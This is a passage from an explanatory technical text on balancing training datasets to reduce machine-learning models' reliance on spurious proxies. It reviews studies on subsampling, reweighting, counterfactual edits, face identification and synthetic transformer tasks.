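| Other men | 66,874 | 1,387 | about 40,700 | 66,874 |
| All | 162,770 | 5,548 | 162,770 | 182,744 |

Subsampling leaves only 3.4% of the images. Reweighting keeps them all, but it draws each image of a blond man about 29 times per pass, and a large network can memorise these images. In a simulation by Idrissi and colleagues, reweighting worked only if training stopped early. The last column shows that the groups don't need to be equal in size to remove the correlation. Adding about 20,000 images of blond men would make 24.2% of both sexes blond, so gender would no longer predict hair colour.

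Idrissi and colleagues compared subsampling and reweighting on four datasets, including CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Training data | CelebA | Waterbirds | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Equal classes, by subsampling | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% |
| Equal groups, by subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
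| Equal groups, by reweighting | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% |

The second row equalises the numbers of blond and non-blond people in CelebA but leaves 94% of the blond people female, and this did not help the worst group. Equalising the groups formed by hair colour and gender did help, with about a ninth as many images, so the improvement came from breaking the association between the two.

On MNLI, balancing gained only one or two points, while a method that keeps shifting weight to whichever group has the highest loss reached 78.0%. All these results also depended on someone identifying the proxy, because the researchers used a validation set with group labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Without those labels, the average for group subsampling fell by 10.4 points.

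Balancing a dataset can shrink it, and the loss of data can cancel the benefit. *When More is Less* (2023) equalised disease prevalence between pairs of hospitals and found that this often, but not always, improved worst-group performance. The benefit was more consistent when the balanced and unbalanced datasets were the same size.

Making counter-examples avoids this loss but can introduce errors. In Alavi's tests on Waterbirds, exact background swaps raised worst-group accuracy from 74.1% to 94.0%, while edits from an image generator raised it only to 80.0%. Across three datasets, only 14 to 43% of the generated edits that passed an automatic check had changed the background. Edits do more harm when they change the feature the model is meant to learn. In a version of the task with two proxies, Alavi randomised the background and let 5% of the edits swap in the other kind of bird while keeping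 the old label. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

### Choosing what to drop without group labels

In June 2026, Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, proposed a way to subsample without knowing the groups. It relies on the tendency of networks to learn proxies first:

1. Train a network and, after each pass, give more weight to the examples with the lowest loss. This strengthens its reliance on the proxy.
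2. Freeze it and train a second network, adding the first one's log-probabilities to its output. The second network then gains little by learning the same proxy.
3. Average each network's loss on every example over all its passes. This average is a cheap stand-in for a memorisation score, which measures how far a model must memorise an example to get it right.
4. Keep examples with a high average loss in the first network, since these are probably exceptions to the proxy.
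5. Fill any remaining places with ordinary examples. For a large subset, choose those that the second network found easiest. For a small one, sample across the whole range of difficulty.

The researchers kept a tenth of each dataset and trained an ordinary network on it. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, on coloured digits, on MetaShift, which contains photographs of objects in varying contexts, and on UrbanCars-B, which contains cars on city and country backgrounds:

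| Dataset | All the data | Random tenth | Group-balanced tenth | Tenth chosen by the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 62.2% | 92.7% | 91.9% |
| Coloured digits | 56.6% | 1.8% | 71.7% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 66.0% | 70.1% | 79.4% |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% | 51.1% | 84.0% | 84.3% |

Dropping data at random lowered accuracy on the worst-performing group every time, so the gains came from choosing which examples to drop. The method matched or beat group balancing on most of the datasets without the labels that balancing needs. However, average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%.

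A mislabelled example would also have a high loss in the first network, so the method might keep errors along with exceptions. The method also works only if the data contains exceptions, and the depression interviews contain none for speaker identity because each person has only one label.

### Equal numbers of people or of images

When training data is concentrated in one group, "balanced" can mean equal numbers of people in each group or equal numbers of images per person. Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022) varied the two separately in *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, which studies programs that identify a face by finding the closest match in a gallery of named images. They trained each network on 70,000 CelebA portraits. One series used 3,967 people with about 18 images each and varied the share of men from 0 to 100%. The other used 7,934 people,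 half of them men, and varied the average number of images per man from 3.5 to 14.1, with images of women making up the rest.

| A group gets more | Effect in training | Effect in the test gallery | When both change together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Its accuracy rises | Its accuracy falls | The effects partly cancel |
| Images per person | Its accuracy rises, up to a point | Its accuracy rises | The effects add up |

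The effects differ in the gallery, where adding people of the same sex creates more possible false matches, while adding images of the right person creates more chances of a correct one. A team that splits a skewed dataset at random into training and test sets can therefore underestimate the gap between the sexes. If women are a minority of the people, the model learns to identify them less well, but the test set also contains fewer women to confuse with one another.

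Equal numbers of men and women did not produce equal accuracy either. Models identified both groups equally accurately when men made up about 10% of the people in training, or supplied about 20% of the images. Networks with random, untrained weights also identified men more accurately, so the training data cannot be the only cause. Adding images per person lowered a group's accuracy once that group had more than 60% of the images. Cherepanova and colleagues traced this drop to the common practice of sampling every person equally often during training, and models trained without that practice were less affected by the imbalance.

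The study measured gaps between groups rather than reliance on a proxy, but the same two targets exist for diagnostic data. In the twenty-speaker example, capping each speaker at 12 recordings would leave about 240 recordings, with nearly the same number from each speaker, but a speaker's identity would predict the label as well as before. Only recruiting more people would make identity harder for the model to use.

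### When one proxy replaces another

Balancing a dataset on one proxy can make a model do worse where another proxy is misleading. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars to study this. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each car stands on a city or country background next to a city or country object, such as a fireplug or a cow. The background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. The researchers then subsampled the training data to balance it on one proxy or both:

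| Balanced on | Images like the training data | Unusual background only | Unusual object only | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |

Some of this may be because balancing discards data. The supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) lists 4,000 training images per class, and only about ten in each class have both an unusual background and an unusual object. Balancing on both proxies leaves about 80 of the 8,000 images, and balancing on one leaves about 800. Small datasets favour simple rules, which could make the model rely more on the remaining proxy. But a method that kept every image and reweighted the groups by background also lowered accuracy on unusual objects, to 69%.

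Li and colleagues conclude that weakening one proxy makes a model rely more on the other. Alavi shows that accuracy can fall even if reliance on the other proxy stays the same. In a linear model with independent features, a feature that is right with probability *q* contributes ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) to the answer, positively when it is right and negatively when it is wrong. Suppose that the car's shape is right 92% of the time, the background 95% and the object 90%, which gives contributions of 2.4, 2.9 and 2.2. For an image where only the background misleads, the total is

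2.4 − 2.9 + 2.2 = 1.7,

and the model is right. Once the object no longer counts, the total is −0.5 and the model is wrong. The object had been compensating for the background by accident. When both mislead, the total rises from −2.7 to −0.5, so the worst case improves even though the other case gets worse.

Alavi proves that in this model, randomising more proxies never lowers worst-group accuracy. Li and colleagues' results fit this, since the lowest figure in each later row of the table is above the first row's 28.4%. Alavi's tests on bird photographs, with the background and a watermark as proxies, also fit. Randomising the background lowered accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising both proxies raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

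Removing one proxy can also actually increase the model's reliance on another. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) gives a linear regression example in which the weight on the remaining proxy rises from 2/3 to 1.

A team that knows both proxies can address both at once without discarding data. Li and colleagues made edited copies of the images, trained a separate final layer for each kind of edit, and trained another classifier to weight the layers. This kept accuracy above 90% in every column of the table.

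### How much balance is enough

A dataset has far more features than anyone can balance. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, illustrate this with four film-review phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears equally often with both labels, so no single word is a proxy. But a model can memorise the pairs, and may then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words as well would remove this proxy, but also everything there is to learn, as in the XOR task. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text leaves no signal.

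They also argue that a model needs some of these associations. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a model that never learned this would have no sensible default when a text doesn't state the reaction. The alternatives they propose include richer context and letting models abstain or ask when the context is insufficient.

The argument rules out perfect balance, but Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that partial balancing removes some proxies and improves generalisation. Under Alavi's model, a team could also stop balancing early, once the intended concept outweighs all the remaining proxies together. In the car example, randomising the background alone would be enough, because the shape's 2.4 exceeds the object's 2.2. In the XOR task, balancing pairs destroys the intended concept. A team that had defined that concept would not do this deliberately, but an automatic filter could do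 so by accident if it drops whatever examples are easy for a strong model.

### When removing a feature lowers accuracy

If a proxy carries real information, a model without it will do worse on data like the training set. Khani and Liang show that removing a proxy can lower accuracy even when it adds nothing to what the other features contain. Suppose the quantity to predict is 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ and the proxy is *s* = *z*₁ + *αz*₂. The only training example has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 0, so it gives no information about the weight on *z*₂. Among the rules that fit this example, training picks the one with the smallest weights. Without the proxy, that rule is 2*z*₁. With it, the rule is *z*₁ + *s*, which equals 2*z*₁ + *αz*₂. The true weight on *z*₂ is 2, so the proxy improves predictions if *α* is between 0 and 4 and worsens them outside that range.

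Khani and Liang found a similar pattern in CelebA when they trained a model on 1,000 labelled images to predict whether someone was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the proxy. Removing the information about earrings lowered overall accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 84.1% for people wearing both, but rose from 33.3% to 59.1% for people wearing only earrings. They also prove that, in their linear setting, removing a proxy can increase the error even when the data is balanced so that the proxy is independent of the label in both training and test data.

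Their remedy is to have a model that uses the proxy label 50,000 additional unlabelled images, then train a model without the proxy on those labels and the original ones. Overall accuracy recovered to 83.2%, and accuracy for people wearing only earrings stayed at 58.7%. In another experiment, removing the proxy reduced accuracy less as the labelled dataset grew.

### An imbalance that helps

The most direct challenge to balancing comes from a synthetic task. In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (July 2026), Chou and Hoang trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sequences of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The label was whether the sum was odd or even, and the proxy was whether the largest number was odd or even. A run succeeded if the network classified all 2,048 test sequences correctly at any check. The proxy gave the wrong answer for every test sequence. The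 table gives the share of 30 runs that succeeded. Attention heads are the components that select which numbers to combine.

| Proxy right in training | Two layers, two heads | One layer, one head |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 33% |
| 70% | 43% | 7% |
| 90% | 77% | 0% |

Chou and Hoang attribute this to vanishing gradients. As in the XOR task, ordinary examples barely change the weights once a network has learned the proxy. In their account, the exceptions then move the weights towards the true rule. A second layer gives the network enough capacity to learn that rule, while in a single layer the two rules compete for the same weights.

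This account is incomplete. If a network relies only on the proxy and predicts with 90% confidence, each exception produces nine times the gradient of an ordinary example. But ordinary examples are nine times as common, so the totals cancel. In the one-layer networks that never stopped relying on the proxy, the ratio was close to this, at 8.8. It averaged 16.8 in the two-layer networks, but the higher ratio may be a result of learning the true rule rather than its cause. Chou and Hoang acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

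Another possibility is that learning this proxy is a step towards learning the true rule, because a network needs to work out whether a number is odd or even for both the proxy and the sum. The two-layer networks trained with the 90% proxy already represented this property strongly when they relied on the proxy most (a rank correlation of 0.80, out of a maximum of 0.867). Those trained with the uninformative proxy reached only 0.29 at the corresponding point. If this explanation is right, the benefit would not extend to the medical datasets, because recognising a speaker is not a step towards recognising depression.

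The result also depends on the task, the number of layers, and the penalty on large weights. With numbers from 0 to 10, the two-layer, two-head networks succeeded in every run even when the proxy was uninformative. On one of the four main tasks, a one-layer network did better than any two-layer network. With a stronger penalty, 15 of the 21 networks that succeeded with the 90% proxy later fell back to nearly their earlier performance.

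Chou and Hoang did not test subsampling or reweighting. Making the proxy uninformative stopped the two-layer networks from learning it strongly, as the causal test predicts, but they could not learn the rule that remained. The networks in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison had an advantage because pretraining had already given them useful features for images or language.
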